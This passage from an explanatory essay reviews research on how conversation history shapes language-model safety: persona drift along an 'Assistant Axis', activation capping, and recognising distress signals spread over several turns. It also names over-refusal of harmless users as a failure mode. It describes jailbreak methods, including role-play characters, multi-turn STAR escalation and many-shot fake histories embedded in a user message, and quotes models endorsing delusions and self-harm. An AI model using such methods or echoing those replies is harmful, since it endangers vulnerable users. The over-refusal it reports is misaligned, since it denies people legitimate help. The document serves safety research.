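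An injected history is therefore an imperfect substitute for a real one, and the error could go in either direction. *DelusionEval* warns that another model's replies may push the tested model away from its normal behaviour. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to another model, including when they judged how harmful a story was. If the same bias applies in conversations, a model would find it harder to back away from its own concessions than from ones it recognised as injected.

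In Lee's conversation, at least, Claude and GPT-5.2 took responsibility for injected replies. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's side of a conversation with unrelated text, it similarly apologised for the "garbage" in its earlier replies. Both models could treat a reply as their own and still correct it.

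## How the assistant's character drifts during a conversation

By the end of Lee's conversation, GPT-4o was writing as Anima, while Claude usually gave up the name. A transcript shows such a change only once it affects what the model writes. In open models, researchers can also look for it in the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues did this in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found a direction in the activations that separates the default assistant from other characters, and they tracked each model's position along it during conversations.

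### How the Assistant Axis works

Lu and colleagues drew up 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester, a ghost and a hive. For each character, a model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. It also gave 1,200 answers as itself. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to rate how fully each answer was in character, and dropped those that weren't.

They then averaged the activations at a middle layer of the network over all the tokens in a character's answers. This average, a list of thousands of numbers, is the character's vector. The direction in which the vectors differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Ghosts, bards and tricksters were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards the other. The default assistant was very close to the consultants' end.

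In another model the main direction might mean something else, so the researchers defined the Assistant Axis by subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average vector of the default assistant − average vector of the other characters

The researchers place a reply on the axis by averaging the activations over its tokens and measuring how far that average lies along the axis. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an assistant average of (3, 1) and a character average of (1, 1). The axis would run along the first number. A reply averaging (2.6, 4) would score 2.6, close to the assistant. If a later reply averaged (1.4, 4), it would score 1.4, meaning the model had drifted toward the character. The second number, which might reflect the topic, doesn't affect the score.

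Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations away from the assistant end and told it to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, instead of as Qwen. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. Base models pushed towards the assistant end more often described themselves in ways typical of therapists and consultants, and less often mentioned a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to come largely from characters that the model learned in pretraining.

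### Which conversations moved the models

Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, with 100 on each subject. The three tested models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user.

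Lu and colleagues also sorted user messages by how close the next reply was to the model's usual assistant character. Models stayed in character when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical advice. They drifted from it when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, asked what their experience felt like, requested writing in a particular voice, or revealed emotional vulnerability. Lee's conversation combines several of these kinds of messages.

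The data mostly suggest that each kind of user message has its own place on the axis, and that the model's reply lands near it. The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. If each message instead pushed the model a little further from its last position, as the word "drift" suggests, the message should have predicted the size of the step better than that. If each kind of message does have its own place, a therapy conversation slides because the user's messages grow more intimate. This would also fit Grok, which joined Lee's story at the first message.

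The history still matters indirectly, since people rarely open a conversation with their most intimate message.

### From drift to harmful replies

A model can leave the assistant's place on the axis without becoming dangerous. Lu and colleagues tested how position relates to harmful answers by combining the 275 characters with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 openings. They recorded where the model's reply to each opening fell on the axis, then followed the opening with 440 harmful questions. Harmful answers were very rare close to the assistant end and became more common further from it. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depends on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

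This is only a correlation, and the character prompts could have changed both the position and the answers. Lu and colleagues therefore intervened directly with a method they call activation capping. At each token, they adjust the activations h with the formula

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, h·v is the current position on it and τ is a threshold near the assistant's usual position. With τ at 2 and an axis of length 1, a token at 0.5 moves up to 2, while a token at 3 stays where it is. The researchers applied the limit at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

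The researchers tested capping on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Across the three models, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the character. Capping reduced harmful answers from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60%, without lowering their performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. After such a reduction, about a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still produce harmful answers.

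The researchers also replayed the user messages from a few conversations that had gone wrong, this time with the models' activations capped. In one original conversation, a user came to believe that he and Qwen were discovering a new theory of AI sentience, and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen replied that he was "touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In the replays, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour, and Llama's reply identified the signs of serious distress.

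Capping changes only the activations, so these replays are better evidence that drift contributed to the harm than the correlation is. But there are few of them, and they started from conversations that had already failed, so they can't show how often drift leads to harm in ordinary emotional conversations. A real user would probably also have responded differently to the capped replies. The large-scale result comes from jailbreaks, where an instruction changes the character all at once.

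### Gradual drift and sudden shifts

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that suppressing one direction in a model's activations stops it from refusing requests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's activations move along this direction during an attack in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. Their automated procedure, STAR, sets up a role that makes a harmful request look legitimate, then pursues the request for up to seven turns. On one set of harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually complied fully with 74.0%, GPT-4o with 94.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 96.1%.

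The researchers needed an open model to read the activations, so they used Llama 3 8B. Its position on the refusal direction was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. They describe this as a steady movement away from refusal, but about 94% of the fall happens by the end of the first turn. By then STAR has also reworded the request and added the role, so only the small decline over the next two turns can be attributed to the conversation itself.

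Other measurements in the study also suggest a sudden change. A measure of how closely the model's internal representations followed the prompt peaked sharply at the names STAR introduced with the role. A two-dimensional t-SNE map of the activations shows one large jump from the refusing region to the complying one, then small steps. However, t-SNE can distort distances, so the size of the jump is weak evidence by itself.

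The conversation history had a causal effect on the model's answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the final request the same and changed what came before it. The model complied less often when they shuffled the earlier turns, cut some of them, or inserted a refusal, especially a late one. The effect of the inserted refusal supports Jordan's evidence that refusals can persist, and the effect of order is another result that the simple Bayesian law can't account for. The researchers did not intervene on the refusal direction during these conversations, so the evidence linking the internal movement to the answers comes from the 2024 work.

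Two physicists at George Washington University have proposed a formula for when a model will tip from acceptable to unacceptable output. The journal *Patterns* published their study on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Johnson and Huo (2026) derive the formula in a February preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. They reduce a model to a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each earlier piece of text gets. The head combines the conversation so far into one vector, and the model then outputs whichever kind of answer aligns best with that vector.

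Let B be the average vector for acceptable answers, D the average for unacceptable ones, and P the vector for one piece of the conversation so far. T is a constant set by the model's design. The number of acceptable answers before the switch is

n* = Σ [(P·B − P·D) × e^(P·B/T)] / [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B/T)]

The sum covers every piece of the conversation, and the result is rounded up to a whole number, or set to zero if it is negative. The formula predicts a delayed switch only if B·D is larger than B·B, that is, when acceptable answers line up better with D than with themselves. Each acceptable answer then moves the blend closer to the tipping point. If B·D is smaller, acceptable answers can reinforce themselves indefinitely.

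The preprint illustrates this with the two-number vectors B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral prompt (0.4, −0.3). With T set to 1 and the prompt appearing twice, the formula gives two acceptable answers before the switch. Placing two pieces of text at (0.2, 0.2), which favour D, between the prompts reduces this number to one, while placing them at (−0.2, −0.2) raises it to four.

As in the Bayesian account, the cause builds up gradually but the output changes suddenly. A sudden failure in a transcript may therefore have been building up beforehand. STAR's results look different, because most of the internal movement also happened in one step.

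The evidence for the formula comes mainly from very small models. The preprint tested it on six, including GPT-2, which had 124 million to 410 million parameters and had not been trained as assistants. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, while always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13. Both errors involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which the vectors place near "flat". According to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), the published version reports 18 correct out of 19 across seven models. The Europa Press article also describes a test in which the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm drew only unacceptable answers in one order and only acceptable ones in another.

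A follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), reports good agreement with the theory in models with up to 12 billion parameters. The preprint's evidence for ChatGPT is only indirect. In an outside study, 53% of GPT-4o's 1,200 replies to risky prompts contained harmful content, in patterns that Johnson and Huo consider compatible with their theory. They could not calculate GPT-4o's tipping point because they had no access to its vectors. They accept that post-training can move the two kinds of answer far enough apart to prevent tipping for particular prompts, but argue that new subjects or attacks could make tipping possible again.

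### Assigned characters that fade

A model playing a persona can also drift back towards the default assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift from an assigned persona within eight rounds of conversation. They thought this might happen because the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. In the role-play experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models playing vampires and witches drifted in this direction and came to refuse more unsafe questions.

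On a standard personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no character. Phrases typical of the character became rarer, and phrases such as "As an AI" became more common. After more than 100 rounds, the number of word patterns that distinguished answers given with the character from answers given without it had fallen by 41%. Even the longest conversations fitted easily within the models' context windows, so a lack of room doesn't explain the drift. Larger models kept to their characters better but still drifted from them.

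The characters faded faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character. This agrees with the finding by Lu and colleagues that practical requests keep a model near the assistant end. In one example from their replays, they told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical answers. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen's position returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question, about a fake passport, in half of the attempts.

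Models can lose an assigned manner during a long conversation, as well as an assigned identity. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed models from three companies, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, through 100 turns. Each model moved towards its own default. Sarcastic personas became less hostile, particularly in the GPT and DeepSeek models, and cold personas became warmer in all three.

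An AI agent can revert to its default identity when its persona drops out of the system-level instructions, even if its context is still full of the persona's words. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines this problem in agents that keep a persona over long periods. In the incident behind the paper, a user contradicted an agent that had reverted, writing "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and it apparently went back to speaking as the persona. The examples in the conversation history had not been enough to maintain the persona, though they may have made it easy to recover.

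Whether fading makes a model safer depends on the persona it started with. If a company assigned a persona more careful than the default, fading would remove the extra care. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a Socratic tutor that is supposed to ask questions but gradually starts giving the answers.

### Conversations that settle into recurring modes

When a model keeps reading its own replies, small habits can reinforce themselves. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors, which are states that a conversation tends to settle into wherever it begins. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. They converted each response into a vector representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average vector for the topic.

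Conversations between copies of the same model started close together for all the models, but by the last turn each model's conversations occupied their own region. Measured in squared distances, the gap between each model's region and the nearest other region was 1.5 to 4.1 times the typical spread within its own region. The regions appeared again when the researchers removed the debating roles and when they repeated some of the runs.

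When two different models talked, one often influenced the other more than it was influenced itself. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the discussion. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude Opus 4 reached a "spiritual bliss" state in more than 90% of conversations with itself. These conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in exchanges of symbols.

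These results suggest one reason why models with similar first replies could differ later, which is that each would be continuing a history it wrote itself. That can't explain the divergence in the experiment with Lee, where all the models read the same history. The results also don't measure harm, and a debate between two models lacks a human who might change the subject.

### Larger and newer models

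Lu and colleagues point out that none of their three models was a frontier model or a reasoning model. There is reason to expect a similar axis in larger models, because the main direction was almost identical in three model families and Gemma's base model already had it. Models could differ much more in how firmly post-training holds them at the assistant end. Capping also seems usable in models that reason before answering. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies it to reasoning tokens, along other directions, to discourage a model from exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

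Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models, so they have to look for drift in the text. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted copies of a real 1,242-turn coding session at 12 points with unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. It also put the same questions to the models after meaningless filler of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 is fully assistant-like, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. For example, a model that had said it had no preference now chose Python.

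The change had often appeared by the earliest measurement and did not grow steadily after that. Replacing part of the session with a summary did not reliably undo it. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the models were responding to real work in general more than to the history of one particular session. A short exchange reminding the model how an assistant answers restored the original manner in nearly every model tested, although control exchanges suggested that part of this effect came from the interruption itself.

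This does not necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed in character while coding, because the two studies measured different things. A model can remain close to the assistant's position on the axis and still answer a personal question more freely, for instance by naming a favourite language, which is harmless. *ContextEcho* shows that frontier models change their manner, but it does not show that these changes lead to unsafe replies.

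Lee's conversation is a harder test of that step because it contains much of what made the smaller models drift. GPT-4o's replies resemble Llama's and Qwen's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more protective, so they either stayed near their default character or drifted from it without the harm that followed in the smaller models. In one reply, Claude spoke as Anima but still sent Lee to outside help, which suggests that a frontier model can lose some of its default character and keep at least part of its concern for the user.

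## How a model uses the history to recognise danger

A conversation history contains evidence about the user as well as about the assistant. "How do I find a new home for my dog?" is an ordinary question from someone who is moving abroad, but it could be part of preparing for suicide if the user wrote an hour earlier that everyone would be better off without them. GPT-5.2 used Lee's history in this way when it refused to design experiments for his theory.

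Several weak signs together can be stronger evidence of danger than any one of them. Suppose that 1% of users are in danger, and that each of five remarks, such as one about not sleeping, is three times as common among them as among other users. With these invented numbers, one remark raises the probability of danger to about 3%, and all five raise it to 71% if they are independent. The combined probability would be lower if the remarks were related, as they often are, since people who sleep badly often eat badly too. But a model that judged each message separately would never estimate more than about 3%.

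Earlier messages often contain information that changes the risk. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rated real ChatGPT conversations from four countries, first alone and then with what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of those rated low-risk alone were rated high-risk once this history was included. The share of high-risk conversations rose most for fitness and lifestyle coaching, by 26 to 30 percentage points. These ratings show what a model could learn from a user's history, which may be more than ChatGPT used.

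Knowing more about a user doesn't always make a model more careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that remembered details about someone's feelings or circumstances can make a harmful request seem justified. Models also respond differently to such details. Of the three models in *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), Gemma changed its replies markedly when a user showed signs of an eating disorder, while Qwen complied with risky requests most often.

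### Warning signs spread over a conversation

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether models combine weak signs of danger. Six models received the same 21 messages asking for everyday help, and replied to each. The user also mentioned in passing five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For depression, these might include poor sleep, a lack of appetite and avoiding friends. In one version, all five signs came in the last message, and in the other they came one at a time, in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

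Three mental health support workers helped design the signs. Two of them also set a standard for the final reply in each scenario. These standards ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. The table shows the percentage of final replies that at least suggested support and the percentage that met the scenario's standard.

| Model | Suggests support, signs together | Suggests support, signs spread out | Meets standard, signs together | Meets standard, signs spread out |
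|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 71 | 59 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 31 | 41 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100 | 68 | 39 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 57 | 26 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 91 | 68 | 59 |

Length can't explain these gaps, because the everyday conversation was the same in both versions. The support workers also set nearly the same standard when the signs were scattered; only one of them lowered it, and only in one scenario.

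The models may have failed to connect the signs, or they may have continued the pattern of their earlier replies. When the signs are spread out, the history includes the model's replies to the first four, so a model that let those signs pass without comment may have done the same with the last. Peart and colleagues also scored only the last reply, so a model that suggested help after the fourth sign got no credit for it.

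Nor do the results show that the earlier signs had no effect, since no model received the last sign without the others. Peart and colleagues review a related experiment on suicide risk that comes closer to measuring this. Three assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they received a user's messages separately, in 50.0% when the messages formed a conversation, and in 87.5% when one prompt contained them all. The history seems to have helped a little, though far less than putting everything in one place. (The combined prompt also told the assistants to consider all the earlier statements.)

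*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found a clearer gain. As the user disclosed more, the odds that a model acknowledged the risk of suicide rose by 62% roughly every two turns. When a user opened by mentioning past suicidal thoughts, the model acknowledged the risk 27% of the time. A 62% rise in the odds would bring that to about 37%.

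### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation and had introduced safety summaries, which carry information from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about things the user said or did earlier that are relevant to a serious risk. If a later request looks harmless on its own but alarming in light of a note, ChatGPT can withhold details, try to calm the situation or suggest a safer alternative.

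OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern, so they are separate from ChatGPT's general memory of a user. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create one, how much earlier context matters and for how long. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI reports these improvements in safe responses:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
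|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The percentages come from internal tests that OpenAI designed to be difficult. They describe how much more often the model gave the intended safe response, presumably compared with its performance before the updates, and don't measure how often ChatGPT responds safely in real conversations. OpenAI gives no starting rates and doesn't say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of 52% could be a rise from 25% to 38% or from 60% to 91%, while a gain of 52 points would require a starting rate of 48% or less. Either way, GPT-5.5 Instant gave the intended response in at most 66% of the harm-to-others tests before the change.

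OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published nine days earlier, shows no such gain. In long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, the model did about as well as GPT-5.3 Instant. The two results are compatible because the system card counts replies that break OpenAI's policies, and a model might overlook a connection between two messages without breaking any. The system card also compares two different models, rather than one model with and without the updates.

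The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. I would want a harder test of over-refusal, with users who mention suicide for harmless reasons, such as novelists and nurses.

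Peart and colleagues ran their tests in June and July, after the announcement, and GPT-5.5 still met the standard in only 3% of the conversations with scattered signs. However, they tested GPT-5.5 through the API with reasoning turned off, and it is a different model from GPT-5.5 Instant. The signs in their conversations also stopped short of a crisis, whereas OpenAI concentrated on acute danger. A model could get better at recognising a suicide plan and still overlook someone who is slowly becoming unwell.

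### Recognising distress without acting on it

A model can recognise danger and do nothing about it. *Lost in Delusion* tested this with 30 invented users, whose stories drew on 40 real cases. Over 16 exchanges, each user went from calm to mild and then moderate distress, and finally to self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm others. The conversations came in matched pairs with the same calm opening, but in the delusional version the user also believed that God had given them a mission, that the chatbot was conscious, or that the two of them had a deep relationship.

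The researchers asked four open-weight models to rate the user's distress before replying. In the last four exchanges, the models chose the highest rating for 94–100% of the messages in the distress-only version and 88–99% in the delusional one. The models' replies varied much more than their ratings. For conversations where the models were not asked for a rating, the table gives the percentage of replies in the last four exchanges that pointed the user towards professional or other human support.

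| Model | Distress only | With delusion |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 42 | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 |

These are averages over three schedules, which differed in how quickly the distress grew. In conversations that gave each phase equal time, OLMo's rate fell from 37.2% to 8.3%, the 4.5-fold drop the paper highlights. The delusional messages contained at least as many words associated with suicide, so a weaker signal of harm doesn't explain the fall.

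OLMo and Qwen could recognise that someone was in danger but mostly failed to act on it. A single safety score would have combined these two abilities. This evidence is limited because the researchers asked about distress directly, and a model that can rate distress on request may not take it into account in an ordinary reply.

For the safer models, the delusion worked as an extra warning. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both started pointing users to help earlier in the delusional conversations. Haiku did so in 67% of its replies to the first mildly distressed message.

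The failures seem to depend on what a model has already accepted. For 50 of the matched pairs, the researchers counted how many replies in a row had gone along with the user's premises. After a run of four or more, the models offered help in 60% of replies in the distress-only version and 24% in the delusional one. Longer runs were associated with more offers of help in the distress-only version (a correlation of +0.26) and fewer in the delusional one (−0.44). Longer runs of emotional validation, such as telling users that their feelings made sense, were associated with fewer offers of help to about the same degree in both versions.

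The researchers call this build-up "narrative debt". In one conversation, Qwen told a student who had stopped going to the dining hall that he was protecting his energy. Four exchanges later, it described his self-harm as a boundary. But the correlations pool six very different models, and a model that readily accepts delusions may also rarely offer help, so they don't establish that the earlier replies cause the failure. Replacing those replies, as Li and colleagues did for coding and mathematics, would show whether they do.

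Newer models can also recognise a risk and still respond badly. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, and examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots saved before replying. When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66% of the replies failed the relevant safety criterion. When it identified the risk but contained a plan for only part of the right response, 58% failed. When it contained a plan for the whole response, 14% failed, although those may have been easier cases.

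In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified the risk but then skipped or postponed a step it should have taken, nearly always because the teenager had already turned down help. The models treated the history as a record of what the user wanted instead of a sign of danger.

*DistressBench* (2026) also reports that models most often fail by recognising the danger but not acting on it fully. Its researchers examined a sample of these failures, and in 21% of the multi-turn ones an earlier reply had mentioned a source of help that the final reply left out. Those models did somewhat better than their final replies suggest, and the same may be true of some models in the experiment by Peart and colleagues.

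### Prompts that tried to close the gap

If a model recognises distress when asked, one possible remedy is to ask it before every reply. *Lost in Delusion* tested this and several alternatives on the four open-weight models, adding the result to the instructions for the reply. The table shows how often, in percent, the models then pointed users to help in the last phase.

| Step before each reply | Distress only | With delusion |
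|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 36 |
| Rate the user's distress | 58 | 38 |
| Summarise the conversation | 41 | 28 |
| Check for delusions | 47 | 39 |
| Check for delusions and recommend a response | 58 | 45 |

Rating the distress helped users who were only distressed and did almost nothing for those with delusions. The models' average scores for enabling harm and confirming delusions also improved slightly, so the paper's abstract is too strong in saying that this fix "backfires". Even for users without delusions, a correct rating sometimes didn't help. Qwen noted that a widow who had stopped taking her blood pressure medication intended to die, then told her that letting go took courage.

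Summaries made things worse, probably because the model repeated the delusion to itself before replying. OpenAI's safety summaries might avoid this problem, because a model trained for safety writes them and includes only facts relevant to a risk.

Checking for delusions and recommending a response worked best, but the check was unreliable. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who had no delusions. When one of these users wanted to try sage and lavender oil for her sick mother, Llama questioned her as though she were losing touch with reality.

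A general safety instruction has limits too. When Mock and colleagues told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first, the failure rate across all criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

### The cost of too much caution

A model that looks for danger in the history will sometimes find it where there is none. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both this error and the failure to notice real danger, using pairs of short conversations about a picture or a description of one. In some pairs, only the first of the user's three messages differs, and it reveals either a harmful aim or a harmless one. For example, a user discussing a picture of people on a cliff might later ask which rocks could give way. The answer could help someone plan an attack or keep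 hikers safe, and only the history shows which the user intends. In other pairs, the first two messages are the same and the third reveals the aim.

GPT-5-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5, for caution in the harmful conversations and for helpfulness in the harmless ones.

| Model | Caution, aim in first message | Helpfulness, aim in first message | Caution, aim in last message | Helpfulness, aim in last message |
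|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 4.15 | 3.40 | 3.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.32 | 3.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.50 | 3.70 | 3.90 | 3.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.85 | 3.65 | 2.45 | 3.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.57 | 2.78 | 2.25 | 3.53 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most cautious model when the aim emerged last, and somewhat less helpful than GPT-5.2. When the aim came first, its helpfulness fell to 2.75. Excessive suspicion may be part of the reason. On multiple-choice questions about those conversations, Opus identified 96% of the harmful aims but only 73% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.2 identified 94% and 87%. (A low helpfulness score can also mean a poor answer instead of a refusal.)

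Liu and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between caution and helpfulness, but their results for GPT-5.2 suggest that it isn't inevitable. When the aim came first, no other model beat GPT-5.2 on either measure. A model that can tell the two histories apart has less need to treat both as dangerous.

A model can act more cautiously without getting better at recognising danger. A defence that adds safety text to the prompt raised Qwen3-VL-8B's caution score from 2.87 to 4.05 when the harmful aim came first, with no loss of helpfulness. But the share of harmful aims the model identified fell from 76% to 54%. OLMo, by contrast, recognised distress but failed to act on it.

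A model can also recognise a danger correctly but be wrong to refuse. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) found that the internal representations behind ordinary refusals also contributed to models refusing people who disclosed suicidal thoughts and wanted support. A test that counted every refusal as safe would score those refusals as successes.

### Two pulls on the same reply

In a history like Lee's, the evidence in the user's messages makes a safe reply more likely, while imitation of the assistant's earlier replies makes it less likely. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the relative strength of these two effects could determine whether the next reply is safe. It uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a safe reply. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 1 mean 73%.

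Suppose that models X and Y both start at 1. Each block of history adds something for the evidence and subtracts something for imitation.

| Model | Evidence per block | Imitation per block | No history | One block | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +1.5 | −0.5 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Y | +0.3 | −1.5 | 73% | 45% | 20% |

The same history makes X safer and Y less safe, although it pushes each model both towards and away from safe responses. In real models, these effects are unlikely to simply add together. Bigelow and colleagues found that later examples have less effect, and *Lost in Delusion* suggests that accepting a user's premises may weaken a model's response to the evidence.

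Even in this simple version, a tester can't work out the two parts from the totals alone. A model Z with +3.0 for evidence and −2.0 for imitation would go from 73% to 88% to 95%, just as X does. The difference would appear if the tester removed the user's warning signs from the history but kept the bad replies. After two blocks, X would still reply safely 50% of the time, and Z only 5%.

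## What safety training on short and long histories changes

The invented models X and Y started out equally safe and differed only in how each block of history changed their safety. Safety training could change either the starting point or the effect of each block. If it only raises the starting point, a long enough bad history will still make the model unsafe. If it changes the effect of each block, the length of the history matters much less.

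### Ordinary training raises the starting point

Anil et al. measured many-shot jailbreaking at several stages of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning. With more training, a harmful reply became less probable when the context contained no examples, but adding examples raised its probability about as fast as before. In their power law for the negative log-probability of a harmful reply, C × n^(−α) + F, where n is the number of examples, training increased C but did not reduce α.

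For example, with the invented values used earlier (C = 8, α = 0.5 and F = 0), the harmful reply reached a probability of 61% after 256 examples.

| Effect of training | Examples needed for 61% |
|---|---|
| None | 256 |
| C doubles to 16 | 1,024 |
| α halves to 0.25 | 65,536 |
| α falls to 0 | No number is enough |

Anil et al. acknowledge that a higher C may be enough to protect a model with a small context window. But they found that attackers can lower C again by combining the examples with another kind of jailbreak.

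They then trained directly against the attack, using histories of up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless reply, and tested with up to 30 examples. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning again raised C and left α largely unchanged. Using such histories for up to half of the reinforcement learning prompts did not qualitatively change these results.

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the Bayesian law. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful requests and three personality tests. Tuning lowered the prior probability of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples their posterior probability still climbed until it levelled off. They conclude that tuning made the model less likely to start out harmful, but no slower to pick up harmful behaviour from examples.

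C and the prior describe a model before it has read any examples, while α and the likelihood ratio describe how quickly the examples move it. Under both laws, ordinary training delays the failure, but the length of the delay can differ. Doubling C from 8 to 16 cuts the starting probability from about 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. Under the power law, an attacker would then need 768 more examples. Under the Bayesian law, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the attacker would need only about 84 more after the same cut in the prior.

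Arora and colleagues trained small models on sequences from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them on only one. A little fine-tuning shifted the models' prior towards that source and left their knowledge of the other four intact. With much more, up to the amount of data used in pretraining, the models also became worse at continuing sequences from the other four. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. The researchers suggest that companies' instruction tuning may leave harmful patterns learnable because it is small compared with pretraining.

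Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, reduced the models' knowledge of all five sources, including the one it was supposed to favour. The Bayesian law's average error was also about three times as large after DPO as after pretraining, so the law separates prior from knowledge less reliably for models trained this way.

### Training on longer histories of misconduct

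Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained against the same attack and did flatten the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to 65 exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user, followed by a refusal or a polite answer. They trained the model only on the final reply in each attack. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number sequences, which they included to preserve the model's other abilities.

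Half of the attacks used the real markers for user and assistant messages. The other half put the fake conversation inside a single user message and used made-up labels. Attackers have to do this when the company hosting a model strips the real markers from users' input.

The researchers tested the model on new questions from the training sources and on two other sets of harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of the model's replies after 48 bad examples (28 for the third set) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate.

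| Test set | No defence | Cleaned input | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
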